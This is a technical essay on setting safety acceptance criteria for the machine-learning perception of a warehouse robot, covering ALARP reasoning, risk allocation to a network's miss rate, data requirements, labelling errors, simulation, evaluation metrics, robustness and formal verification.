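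The same problem arises with situations. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) proposes two kinds of risk acceptance criteria for automated vehicles. Global criteria apply to statistics for the system's overall performance, and scenario-based criteria apply to the risk in particular situations. The limits also depend on the stakeholders concerned. For the robot, a scenario-based criterion might cap the miss rate for kneeling people separately, so that good results for standing people could not offset poor results for kneeling people. The paper leaves open how the two kinds of criteria fit together. It also requires confidence that unforeseen situations will not break the limits, which is much harder to establish than a miss rate for kneeling people.

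Rare, severe accidents are hard to price because their frequency and consequences are uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. In the bumper calculation, the share of uncaught misses that kill someone was a guess. If it is 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 100, the benefit falls to about £4,000 and the cost is 7.5 times the benefit, well above the factor of three.

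According to HSE's checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure unless the analysis already uses the extreme value. Here, 7.5 is only 2.5 times the disproportion factor of 3, so the warehouse still has no good case for leaving the bumpers out. This reasoning works well when the uncertainty is a factor of three, but when nobody knows an accident's frequency to within a factor of 1,000, the calculation is of little use and the decision has to rest on good practice and absolute limits.

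### A fixed target plus ALARP

In 2021, Klaes, Adler and colleagues proposed using both a fixed target and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) for AI components. With only a fixed target, the developer can stop reducing risk as soon as the system meets it, while ALARP alone gives a tester no number to check. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) presents the proposal as part of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI.

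They start from the difficulty of extending safety integrity levels to AI. A standard could list AI measures for each level, as IEC 61508 does for ordinary software, and these should be as effective as the software measures for the same level. But the standards have no metric for the effectiveness of software measures. Their target failure probabilities apply only to random hardware faults. For level 4, the highest, the target is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand, while models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, even after developers have applied many state-of-the-practice measures.

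Adler and Klaes therefore suggest a generic argument that each project adapts. The developer first shows that conventional software could hardly replace the learned model, and then that measures such as plausibility checks have reduced the consequences of its failures as far as reasonably practicable. After that, each learned model needs support for two claims:

- The developer has reduced the probabilities of its critical failures as far as reasonably practicable.
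- The remaining probabilities meet the target.

The claims need different evidence. Training on images of dusty lenses can support the first claim because it reduces failures, but only testing and operation can show how many remain. Suppose the robot's network misses 1 encounter in 12,000. It meets a target of 1 in 10,000, but if a week of labelling images of kneeling people would halve the misses, the ALARP claim fails. Another team might do everything reasonable and still have a network that misses 1 in 4,000. That team can support the ALARP claim but doesn't meet the target, so it has to slow the robot down, improve the back-up or go back to a laser scanner.

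The first step is likely to be the most contentious. A laser scanner can stop a robot for a person in its path, so the developer has to explain what the cameras add. They might, for instance, detect an arm reaching out above the scanner's operating height. Adler and Klaes only outline the argument, without specific measures or numbers, so it remains unclear how much extra training or testing is reasonably practicable.

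*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) defines model risk as the expected impact of using a model and shows how to calculate it. For each true situation, the method multiplies the probability of each output by the impact of acting on it and adds up the results. It then averages these totals, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in radiographs of welds. They compare it with a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks any weld the network flags for one of two serious defects. Human inspection costs £350 per radiograph. For a sound weld, the expected cost is £350 with the inspector, £93 with the network and £44 with the hybrid. For a cracked weld, the expected cost, including repairs and possible failures, is £1,350 with the inspector, £3,156 with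 the network and £3,441 with the hybrid. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the cheapest choice when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. The same network can therefore be the best choice on one construction site and a bad one on another.

The analysis also accounts for the limits of test evidence. The network correctly identified all 60 test welds with lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach deep enough into the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues combine these results with their starting assumptions and put the probability that the network will pass such a weld as sound at 1 in 64, not zero. With an average failure cost of £97,500, this adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

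They then estimate that perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for a project with 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration. If further verification costs more than this, they consider the model risk ALARP.

This stopping point is more lenient than the legal test in *Edwards*, which allows the developer to stop only when the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, not merely greater than them. A factor of three would raise the limit to about £15,300, if all the benefits counted as safety benefits. HSE also states that a cost-benefit analysis alone does not make an ALARP case. The method is useful for identifying where more testing would change a decision, but it cannot show that a risk to people is acceptable.

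### From the robot's risk to the network's miss rate

The fleet with bumpers met every rule in the table with at most one uncaught dangerous miss per million hours. Assume one encounter per robot per hour and a back-up that catches 99 of every 100 misses by the network. The rate of uncaught misses is then the encounter rate, multiplied by the network's miss rate and by the share of misses that the back-up lets through. Let T be the tolerable rate of uncaught misses per hour, r the number of encounters per hour and c the share of misses that the back-up catches. The network's miss rate p has to satisfy

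p ≤ T / (r × (1 − c)) = 10⁻⁶ / (1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴

The network may therefore miss at most 1 encounter in 10,000. The arithmetic is trivial, but the result depends heavily on its inputs:

| Assumption | Alternative | The network may miss at most |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter per hour | Ten, as with 200 encounters in a 20-hour day | 1 in 100,000 |
| The back-up catches 99 of 100 misses | It catches 90 of 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
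| The network may use the whole risk allowance | Half goes to faults in the cameras, stop check and brakes | 1 in 20,000 |
| The robots have padded bumpers | No bumpers, with MEM as the limit | 1 in 50,000 |

If all four alternatives apply, the limit is 1 in 10 million. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a figure of 1 in 10,000 without the assumptions behind it.

The division also relies on assumptions that do not appear as numbers in the formula. The back-up has to catch 99% of the encounters that the network misses, which are probably the difficult ones, not just 99% of all encounters. If both sensors tend to miss the same people, the true figure will be lower. Hours have to be counted the same way throughout, because including time on the charger as operation would make the encounter rate look lower than it is. The formula counts all uncaught misses as equally dangerous, although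 a collision at full speed is worse than one at a crawl. It also leaves out unnecessary stops. Adler and Klaes note that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be critical, for example if a sudden stop throws a heavy load off the robot.

The miss rate p is the network's true rate in service, not its score in a test. A team needs tens of thousands of test encounters to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, even if the network misses none of them. The test must also have the same mix of situations as the warehouse. If 1% of encounters involve a kneeling person and the network misses 1 in 100 of these but nobody else, it just meets the target. In another warehouse, where workers kneel to pack the lower shelves, 5% of encounters involve a kneeling person, and the same network misses 1 in 2,000 overall.

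## Acceptance criteria for data

The limit of one dangerous miss per 10,000 encounters applies to encounters in the warehouse, but a team can only train and test the network on recorded or simulated ones. If nobody kneels in the data, the network could score perfectly and the vehicle could still drive into a kneeling packer. The team therefore needs criteria for the data before it can rely on any test score.

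Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, derives these criteria from the hazard analysis by asking four questions:

1. Does every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis have data?
2. For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
3. For each of those situations, are the test data plentiful and diverse enough?
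4. Are the results stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group?

ISO/IEC suggest methods for each question but set no limits. The limits below are illustrative.

### From hazards to data requirements

The team first translates each hazardous scenario into attributes it can look up in the data. "The robot fails to stop for a worker packing a low shelf" might become "posture kneeling, distance under 3 metres, lower body behind a shelf". ISO/IEC suggest looking for scenarios in existing hazard lists, the history of similar systems, brainstorming sessions with users, and unusual cases from early trials. For the most demanding applications, they add a systematic method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a collision to its possible causes.

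*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also applies such methods to the data set itself. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), reviewers go through a design with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the robot's data, these might lead them to ask whether there are no images of people on ladders, too few images from the night shift, or wrong distances for people behind wire mesh. FMEA starts from individual faults in collection or labelling and traces their effects, so it can miss faults that only matter in combination.

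The acceptance criterion can be a table that lists every hazardous scenario with a count of matching encounters in the training and test data. The data pass if every count is at least 200. A reviewer can check this with a database query, but the query cannot find a scenario that the hazard analysis left out. If the analysis missed a worker lying on the floor to reach under a rack, the data could still pass without containing any such encounter.

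### Covering the variations

The six conditions from the verification example can serve as attributes here: posture, clothing, lighting, floor, distance, and whatever partly hides the person. They have 4,096 combinations, so staging 50 encounters for each would take 204,800 encounters.

ISO/IEC suggest combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software that covers every small group of values instead of every full combination. Six attributes with four values each form 15 pairs of attributes. Each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, which makes 240. "Dark overalls in dim light" is one of them. A test case has one value for each attribute, so it covers 15 value pairs, and at least 240 / 15 = 16 cases are necessary. Sixteen would be enough only if no value pair occurred twice, which is possible for five such attributes but not for six. The smallest known set for six has 19 cases.

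Changing one condition at a time from a normal scene also takes 19 cases but covers only 105 of the 240 pairs, fewer than the pairwise design covers.

At the lowest requirement level, ISO/IEC ask for some data on each attribute linked to a major risk and on combinations of serious risk factors. At the middle level, they add pairwise coverage. At the highest level, the team sets a standard for each risk, which may mean covering every group of three values. The robot has 1,280 such groups, and 64 cases can cover them all. A checkable criterion is that every pair of values occurs in at least 30 test encounters, except pairs the team has listed as physically impossible.

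Full coverage only means that the test cases exist, and the network could fail all of them. Pairwise coverage also leaves most combinations of three or more attributes untested. For any three attributes, 19 cases include at most 19 of the 64 possible combinations, so the tests will probably miss a failure that requires kneeling, dark overalls and dim light together.

The miss rate on a pairwise set is also not the miss rate in service. About a quarter of the cases in the set show a kneeling person, so the network that just met the target by missing 1 in 100 kneeling people and no one else would miss about 1 in 400 encounters in the set. To estimate the rate in service, the team has to measure the miss rate for each posture and weight it by how often that posture occurs in service.

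### Enough data from enough people

The team can calculate statistically how many test encounters it needs from the failure rate it wants to claim. Diversity is harder to calculate. A team could collect 2,000 images of kneeling people in one afternoon by photographing three workers in identical orange vests, and the network might learn to recognise the vests.

Nobody can list every way two images differ, so ISO/IEC rely largely on controlling how the data are collected. The team examines where the data come from and records what it did to prevent bias. At the middle level, it also estimates how often each attribute value occurs in reality and compares this with the data. At the highest level, it looks for correlations between features outside the attribute list, which might reveal the vests.

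For the robot, the criterion might require at least 40 people and 10 recording days for each scenario, with no person in more than 5% of the encounters. Some scenarios will fall short, and for these ISO/IEC let the team relax the coverage standard, as long as it records the decision and tests each case individually against the original standard during system integration. This is a reasonable concession for rare situations, but it moves the work to a stage where each test costs more.

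### Stable results and separate data sets

The question about stability concerns the network's results, so the team can answer it only after training. The data supply the groups of inputs that should give the same answer. In metamorphic testing, engineers change an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, mirroring an image moves the worker from left to right but keeps the worker at the same distance.

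A criterion for the robot might use 500 encounters with 20 harmless changes each, such as slight flicker or noise. The estimated distance to the person may change by no more than 0.05 metres, a third of the 0.15-metre error margin, and the stop decision may never change. A network that places a worker at 6 metres in all 20 versions is stable even if that distance is wrong, so the team also has to compare the estimates with the true distances.

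Results can also look stable because the test images are nearly the same as images the network saw in training, a problem called leakage. If the cameras record ten images a second and the team divides the images at random, almost every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two public driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test parts often show the same places. When the researchers separated the parts geographically, systems that draw road maps performed significantly worse.

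The robot's team can assign each whole recording to either the training set or the test set, and keep each worker in only one of them. It can then search for remaining near-duplicates across the two sets with a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar images. Testing in the training aisles is fair if the safety case covers only that warehouse, but it gives little evidence of how the robot will perform in another customer's building.

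### Label errors that hide misses

The labels for the depth network are mostly distances from a laser scanner mounted next to the cameras. If the scanner and camera clocks differ by 0.1 seconds while the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, the distances to stationary objects are wrong by 0.15 metres, which uses up the whole margin. Limiting the clock difference to 0.01 seconds would keep this error to 0.015 metres.

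People also mark where each person is, so that the team can score encounters. The sample labelling policy in TR 5469 relies on independent annotators, but simple agreement between them can be misleading when people are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark a person in 200 of 10,000 images, and 150 of these are the same images. They disagree on only 100 images, so they agree on 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, here 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608:

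κ = (0.99 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value of 0.74 gives a better idea of how often the annotators disagree about the people, which is what matters.

The same counts give an estimate of how many people both annotators missed. The second annotator found 150 of the 200 people the first one marked, or 75%. If the annotators work independently and all their marks are correct, the 200 people the second annotator marked are also about 75% of the total, so the total is about 267. Together they found 250, so about 17 remain unmarked. The true number missed is probably higher, because a person crouching in shadow is hard for both annotators to see.

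Missing labels for people do the most harm in the test set. If 1 encounter in 1,000 has an unlabelled person, a test of 30,000 encounters has about 30 of them. The limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters allows only three misses in the whole test. But the network could miss all 30 people and still get a perfect score, because those encounters are labelled as having a clear path.

When the network detects an unlabelled person, the detection counts as a false alarm. Reviewing false alarms therefore reveals labelling errors for people the network detected, but not for those it missed. A random audit finds both kinds of error if it is large enough. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an audit of 300 encounters has a 74% chance of finding no errors, and an audit of 3,000 has a 5% chance.

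But even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be as large as the miss rate the team wants to measure. An audit with a 95% chance of finding at least one error at that rate has to include about 30,000 encounters, which is the entire test set. It makes more sense to record every test encounter with a second source, such as radio tags on the workers, and to require a label for every tagged person who enters the robot's path.

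### What the cameras deliver

The images also have to resemble those the robot's cameras will produce in service. If the team records with cameras 1.2 metres above the floor but the production robot has its cameras at 0.9 metres, the network learns from the wrong viewpoint. Criteria for camera height, angle, resolution and exposure are easy to write and check.

Cleaning the data can make the test easier than the robot's real work. Suppose 4% of live images contain glare from the loading doors, but only 0.1% of images in the data set do, because somebody removed most of them as poor quality. The team should compare brightness, blur and glare in the data set with a month of recordings from the robot, and keep bad images in roughly the proportion the robot will encounter.

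Large data sets also need compression, and lossy methods discard detail. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend compressing training, validation and test data in the same way, and comparing models trained on the original images with models trained on the compressed ones. They also recommend targeted tests for rare, safety-critical scenarios, because damage from compression in those scenarios might not affect average performance. For the robot, the comparison should include live images, which may not be compressed.

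### When to trust simulated images

A simulator can place a person behind a rack without endangering anyone, and its labels are exact. However, the images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network. The TR 5469 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards lists four attributes to assess before a team relies on a simulator:

- Fitness for purpose: whether the simulator suits the test objective and the operating conditions.
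- Capability: whether simulated tests reveal faults.
- Correctness: whether the code and calculations are sound.
- Accuracy: whether the results match reality.

These attributes limit what the simulated data can support. For example, a team that excludes night work has no reason to validate its camera models in low light, so it cannot later use the simulator to argue that the robot is safe at night.

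ISO/IEC mention realistic rendering, measured correlation with real data, and images that human observers cannot tell apart from real ones as possible evidence. Human judgement seems the weakest of these, since a network may react to patterns of noise that people do not notice. A better test would be to rebuild 200 difficult real encounters in the simulator and run the network on both versions. Suppose it misses 12 people in the real images and 11 in the simulated ones. The totals are close, but if only two encounters produce a miss in both versions, the simulator does not reproduce the causes of failure. The criterion might therefore require at least 10 of the 12 real misses to recur in simulation.

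*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists the suitability of synthetic data for the operational domain as an open challenge. Abbaspour and colleagues, by contrast, propose using simulators or generative models to create hazardous scenes with deep shadows, and describe tests on these scenes as objective evidence of safety. This evidence is convincing only if the team has already compared real and simulated shadows.

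### AMLAS and the SMIRK specification

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a staged method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. In the data management stage, the team writes data requirements, produces data sets, checks them against the requirements, and writes an argument that includes the assumptions, trade-offs and remaining uncertainties.

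*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians on rural roads. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They wrote 20 data requirements, grouped by four properties:

| Property | What it concerns | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data belong to the conditions in which the system is meant to work | 7 | Camera position matches the car |
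| Completeness | Whether the data cover all those conditions | 7 | Pedestrians are 10 to 100 metres away |
| Balance | How many examples there are of each kind | 3 | Some images contain no pedestrian |
| Accuracy | Whether measurements and labels are right | 3 | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

The developers ran each of eight pedestrian models through 616 scenarios, or 4,928 in total. In 560 of them the pedestrian crosses the road, with combinations of four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions. In the other 56 the pedestrian walks along the road. Another 100 scenarios contain cones, cubes and other shapes for which the car should not brake. To prevent leakage, the developers put each pedestrian model into only one of three data sets: development, internal testing or independent verification. The only child model is in the verification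 set, so the network had to detect a child without having trained on one.

Several of the requirements are precise enough to check against the scenarios, and one of them is not met. The data are supposed to include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, but the slowest pedestrian in the listed scenarios walks at 1 m/s (3.6 km/h). As evidence that the data meet this requirement, the developers cite the varied shapes of the boxes around pedestrians, which indicate different arm and leg movements, but querying the data for speed would have exposed the gap.

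Their pairwise coverage has a similar problem. They reduced 2,430 combinations for system tests to 25 scenarios and reported that these cover every pair of values. But six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. Only one of the 25 has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car.

SMIRK's balance requirements depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Children and young adults make up 23% of Sweden's population and 27% of pedestrian accidents with vehicles, but only 12% of the fatal ones. SMIRK's developers chose to make the data resemble the fatal accidents, so children account for 12.5% of it, and they raised the share of women for fairness. A team that cared equally about serious injuries might have doubled the number of children.

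The verification results also show why having data is not enough. The network found 97.9% of the pedestrians overall, but only 84% of those at the edge of the image, who were entering or leaving the camera's view. This group accounts for only 1,031 of the 208,884 images, so it hardly affects the overall rate. SMIRK missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, well under its limit of 7%. In a warehouse, where people step out from between racks, missed pedestrians at the edge of the image would need their own limit.

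### Signing off the data set

The road-vehicle document ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set much like a piece of safety-related software. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, the life cycle has six phases:

1. Requirements: the team derives them from the system's safety requirements and operating conditions.
2. Design: it plans the sources, labels and division of the data.
3. Implementation: it collects or generates the data and labels them.
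4. Verification: it checks the data against the requirements.
5. Validation: it checks whether the data suit their intended use.
6. Maintenance: it updates the data as conditions change.

Safety analyses accompany the first three phases and can add requirements. The document also names nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The survey of standards in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for machine learning more generally.

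A data set can pass verification and still be unsuitable for its purpose, which only validation could reveal. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated correctly fails, but 10,000 annotated images of empty roads would pass. Another sample requirement excludes pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden, who are probably the hardest to detect. It sets no minimum for partly hidden pedestrians, so a data set without any would also pass.

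Traceability helps expose such requirements. According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and its data requirements. One of their sample safety requirements limits differences in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas to 2%. The data then need enough images from each area to measure a difference that small. A reviewer who asks why the data set contains 3,000 rural images can follow the link back to the safety requirement.

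The chain has to start with a target for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the vehicle's risk criterion into such targets. According to the paper, this has not been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The robot's team does have such a target, 1 in 10,000.

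Before sign-off, someone outside the development team should review both the requirements and the results. SMIRK's developers held a formal inspection of the data specification, in which reviewers from the partner organisations worked alone before comparing their findings. A separate company led the verification. For the robot, the sign-off should list the exact version of the data, the result for each criterion, and every exception and who accepted it. If the team later adds 5,000 images of wet floors, the data becomes a new version, and the team has to repeat at least the checks on coverage, labels and leakage.

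## Acceptance criteria for training and model verification

A data set that meets all its criteria can still produce a bad network. The TR 5469 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that training may fail to encode the intended behaviour for each risk even when the data are well designed. Training is partly a random search, and Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that the resulting network can be wrong even about its own training examples. The team therefore needs criteria for the network itself and has to apply them before freezing the weights.

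### Why average accuracy misleads

Teams track accuracy during training because a single number makes progress easy to see. ISO/IEC accept that higher accuracy suggests a better network, but consider accuracy generally insufficient for functional safety. Any metric leaves out some of the information in the results, and the missing information may show a safety problem.

Suppose the robot's team tests two versions of the depth network on 10,000 encounters with 20 images each. The robot stops in time if the network finds the person in at least one of the last five images before it is too late to brake. (All figures for the robot are illustrative.)

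| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which it overlooks the person | 4,000 of 200,000 | 2,000 of 200,000 |
| Image accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Encounters in which it overlooks the person in all of the last five images | 1 | 12 |

The new version is better at detecting distant people, who appear in most of the images, but it fails to detect 12 kneeling people all the way to the braking point. Those 12 encounters supply only 240 images, so they barely affect the accuracy. A team that chose the more accurate version would halve the errors but have twelve times as many dangerous misses.

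Research on road vehicles has the same problem. The usual score for object detectors is average precision, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of objects detected). *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises average precision for including every object within range while neglecting safety-relevant information such as object type and speed.

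*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through a single street scene. The detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist the car might hit. The paper's safety score for the scene is 0, because such a collision would probably be fatal.

### Building a better criterion

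The team first has to define a correct output. If the network places a person too near, the robot stops unnecessarily. Placing her too far away is much worse, because the robot may hit her. A correct output might therefore place the nearest part of the person no more than 0.15 metres too far away.

The nearest part matters because a packer's body may be 1.9 metres away while her outstretched arm is at 1.4. A network that misses the arm still gets most of her pixels right. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a similar weakness in scores that measure how well a predicted box overlaps the real object. These scores may not reflect how serious it is when the box fails to cover the side facing the vehicle.

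The next step is to weight errors by hazard. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. For a stationary object at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and reacts in half a second. If it fails to detect a person 6 metres away, it must brake at 0.2 m/s² to avoid her. At 2 metres it must brake at 0.9 m/s², and at 1.35 metres at 1.9 m/s², which is the most its brakes can deliver. The team could weight misses by the braking required, counting one at 6 metres as about a tenth of a miss, one at 2 metres as half, and one at 1.35 metres or less as a full miss.

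Kaul and colleagues compared three detectors on nuScenes. The detector with the highest precision for cars, 0.86, missed 919 cars that would have required braking of at least 4 m/s², while the other two missed 696 and 764. Part of the difference is that it had the lowest recall and so missed more cars overall. But 24% of its misses would have required braking this hard, compared with about 21% for each of the others.

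These counts are upper bounds. The method includes any object the car could reach and ignores lanes, so about 90% of the serious misses involved other cars outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding failures worth examining, not for safety certification.

*EPSM* (2025) also weights a miss by the severity of the possible collision. For the robot, a miss with a full load would count for more than a miss with an empty platform. However, the weighted score still averages over misses, so ten distant misses could add up to the same score as one collision. It seems best to use the weighted score to compare versions during development and a plain count of dangerous misses to decide on release.

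That count needs whole encounters, but criteria for pixels and images help engineers find the cause of a failure. The team might set these limits:

- Pixels: at least 99% of the pixels on a person are no more than 0.15 metres too far away.
- Images: the network finds the person in at least 98% of images, separately for each posture.
- Sequences: the stop signal comes in time in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters.

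Only the limit for sequences follows from the robot's risk target, so a network that failed it would not be acceptable even if it met the other two limits.

### Generalisation

A network generalises if it works on encounters that were not in its training data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* describes the basic test, in which the team runs the network on verification data produced independently of the training data, and goes back to data collection or training if the error is too high. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for checks during training that help them choose settings. Those checks are weak evidence of safety, because the team has adjusted the network to do well on them.

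Verification data can lose their independence in the same way. Suppose the team trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 3 in 10,000, and tests them all on the same 10,000 encounters. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version scores perfectly, and the team would probably release it even though it misses three times as many people as the limit allows. The criterion should therefore allow only one run on the final test set and require new test data if the network fails.

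Cross-validation tests how much the result depends on the choice of training data. The team could divide the workers into five groups and train five networks, leaving out a different group each time and testing on that group. Suppose the miss rates are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 10 per 10,000. The average is 3, but the rate for the last group, which may include the only workers in long coats, is more than three times that. A possible criterion is that no group's rate exceeds twice the average.

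Cross-validation cannot replace the final test, because none of the five networks is the one that goes into the robot.

### Robustness and the maximum safe radius

Tests with dust or flicker measure robustness to disturbances that the testers anticipated. Adversarial testing searches for the most harmful change within a limit. One common method, projected gradient descent, calculates the direction in which to change each pixel to make the person seem further away. It changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The search can expose weaknesses that random noise would rarely reveal, so it is useful even if a warehouse robot never faces an attacker.

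Local robustness makes this precise. A network f is locally robust at an image x if no image within a small distance ε changes its decision:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here f(x) is the decision to stop or continue, and xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 1/255, each value in an ordinary digital image can move up or down by one step. The maximum safe radius is the largest ε for which the decision never changes.

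If an adversarial search finds a harmful change at 4/255, the radius must be smaller than that. A search that finds nothing may have missed a harmful change, but formal verification can prove that none exists. If verification proves that there is no harmful change within 1/255 and a search finds one at 4/255, the radius lies between the two.

A verification tool starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every later value in the network. Suppose part of a network computes 3x − 2x, where x lies between 1 and 2. A simple calculation bounds each term separately, giving 3 to 6 for 3x and 2 to 4 for 2x, so it puts the difference between −1 and 4. The true range is 1 to 2, because the two terms rise together. If safety requires that the result is never negative, the simple calculation cannot prove it. Splitting the range of x at 1.5 gives results of 0 to 2.5 and 0.5 to 3, which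 proves the requirement. Better tools track how values depend on each other and so need fewer splits, but a large network may still need too many to compute in a reasonable time.

### How far formal verification has come

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest, which that year ranked seven verification tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The large penalty is sensible for safety work because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

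The problems range from a collision-detection network with 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of them may be beyond any current tool. The proposers of the vision transformer problems, which use a newer type of image network, reduced the number of layers because larger versions were very hard to verify. The two vision transformers in the set have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of tiny images correctly. The task is to prove that they are robust at ε = 1/255. A 640 × 480 colour image from the robot has 300 times as many values as one of these images.

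Even a successful proof covers very little of what the robot will encounter:

- The network may be wrong about the original image, in which case the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images.
- The next image usually lies outside the region. As the robot moves, the edge of a dark sleeve passes over pixels that showed a pale wall, and those values change by far more than 1/255.
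- The region excludes many ordinary changes, such as a shadow across the worker's legs.
- A proof for 2,000 test images gives no guarantee about a posture that is missing from them.

Some of the competition's problems describe the scene instead of individual pixels. In one, a generator network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance across a small range of distances and backgrounds. This problem has only five inputs and is much closer to what the robot's team needs to know. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so the team would still have to show that those pictures resemble real ones.

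For now, a realistic criterion for the robot might combine search and proof. It would use 2,000 images taken just before the braking point. An adversarial search must find no change of up to 2/255 that cancels a stop on any of these images, and a verification tool must prove robustness to changes of up to 1/255 on at least 90% of them. Images on which the tool runs out of time count as unproven.

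### Interpretability

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how much it influenced the network's output. In their weld-inspection example, Di Francesco and colleagues use one for a radiograph that the network classified correctly. The map highlights the dark line where weld metal is missing, which they treat as evidence that the network classifies on valid grounds. A map for the robot might show that the network responds to orange vests instead of people.

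But a plausible map can be wrong about what the network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tests this by deleting pixels in the map's order of importance. Over 200 images, the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast as when pixels were deleted at random. Another method produced sharper maps that fitted tightly around the fingers. When only the highlighted area was kept, confidence fell by 97% on average, so the network must have been using more of the image.

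The robot's team could require that deleting parts of the image in the map's order reduce the network's confidence at least twice as fast as deleting them at random. This would reject useless maps, but an image with holes is unlike anything from the robot's cameras, so the holes themselves may cause part of the drop in confidence.

*xAI-CV* (2025) also reports that heat maps are often sensitive to noise or small changes in the model, and that they do not reveal which concept the network has learned. A highlighted vest could mean "person" or just "bright area". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for. Most existing tests examine why a network gave one answer, not why it gave that answer rather than another. An engineer investigating a dangerous miss needs to know why the network gave 6 metres rather than 2.

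*Output Type Before Quality*, the rubric from June 2026, assesses which types of explanation could serve each safety task if they were done well. It scores six types against its 19 criteria. Grad-CAM, a common kind of heat map, satisfies two, partly satisfies three and fails 14, and the paper accepts it only for model verification. It accepts SHAP, which ranks inputs by their contribution to the output, for verification and for defining safety requirements. It requires causal models for hazard identification, data management and incident investigation because, on its reading, the standards require a chain from cause to effect, which neither a heat map nor a ranking contains. In one driving clip, a change in brightness was followed by a 32-metre deviation in the planned path, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible causes.

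A causal model has the right form but can still have the wrong content. In a trial on 1,996 driving clips, the fitted model linked only three of seven disturbances to changes in the vehicle's path, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. The researchers, all Nvidia employees, scored the methods themselves and tested one driving system, so others still need to check the rubric.

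For the robot, a controlled comparison would often be more useful than any map. The team can film the same 50 workers in the same positions with and without vests. If the network misses 1 worker with a vest and 9 without, the vests affect detection.

### Evidence about the training process

Tests can only reveal errors that the test data happen to trigger, so ISO/IEC also recommend analysing the training process itself with a process FMEA. For the robot, part of the analysis might look like this:

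| Step | Possible failure | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize the images | Labels keep their old size | The network learns wrong distances | Draw the labels over 200 resized images |
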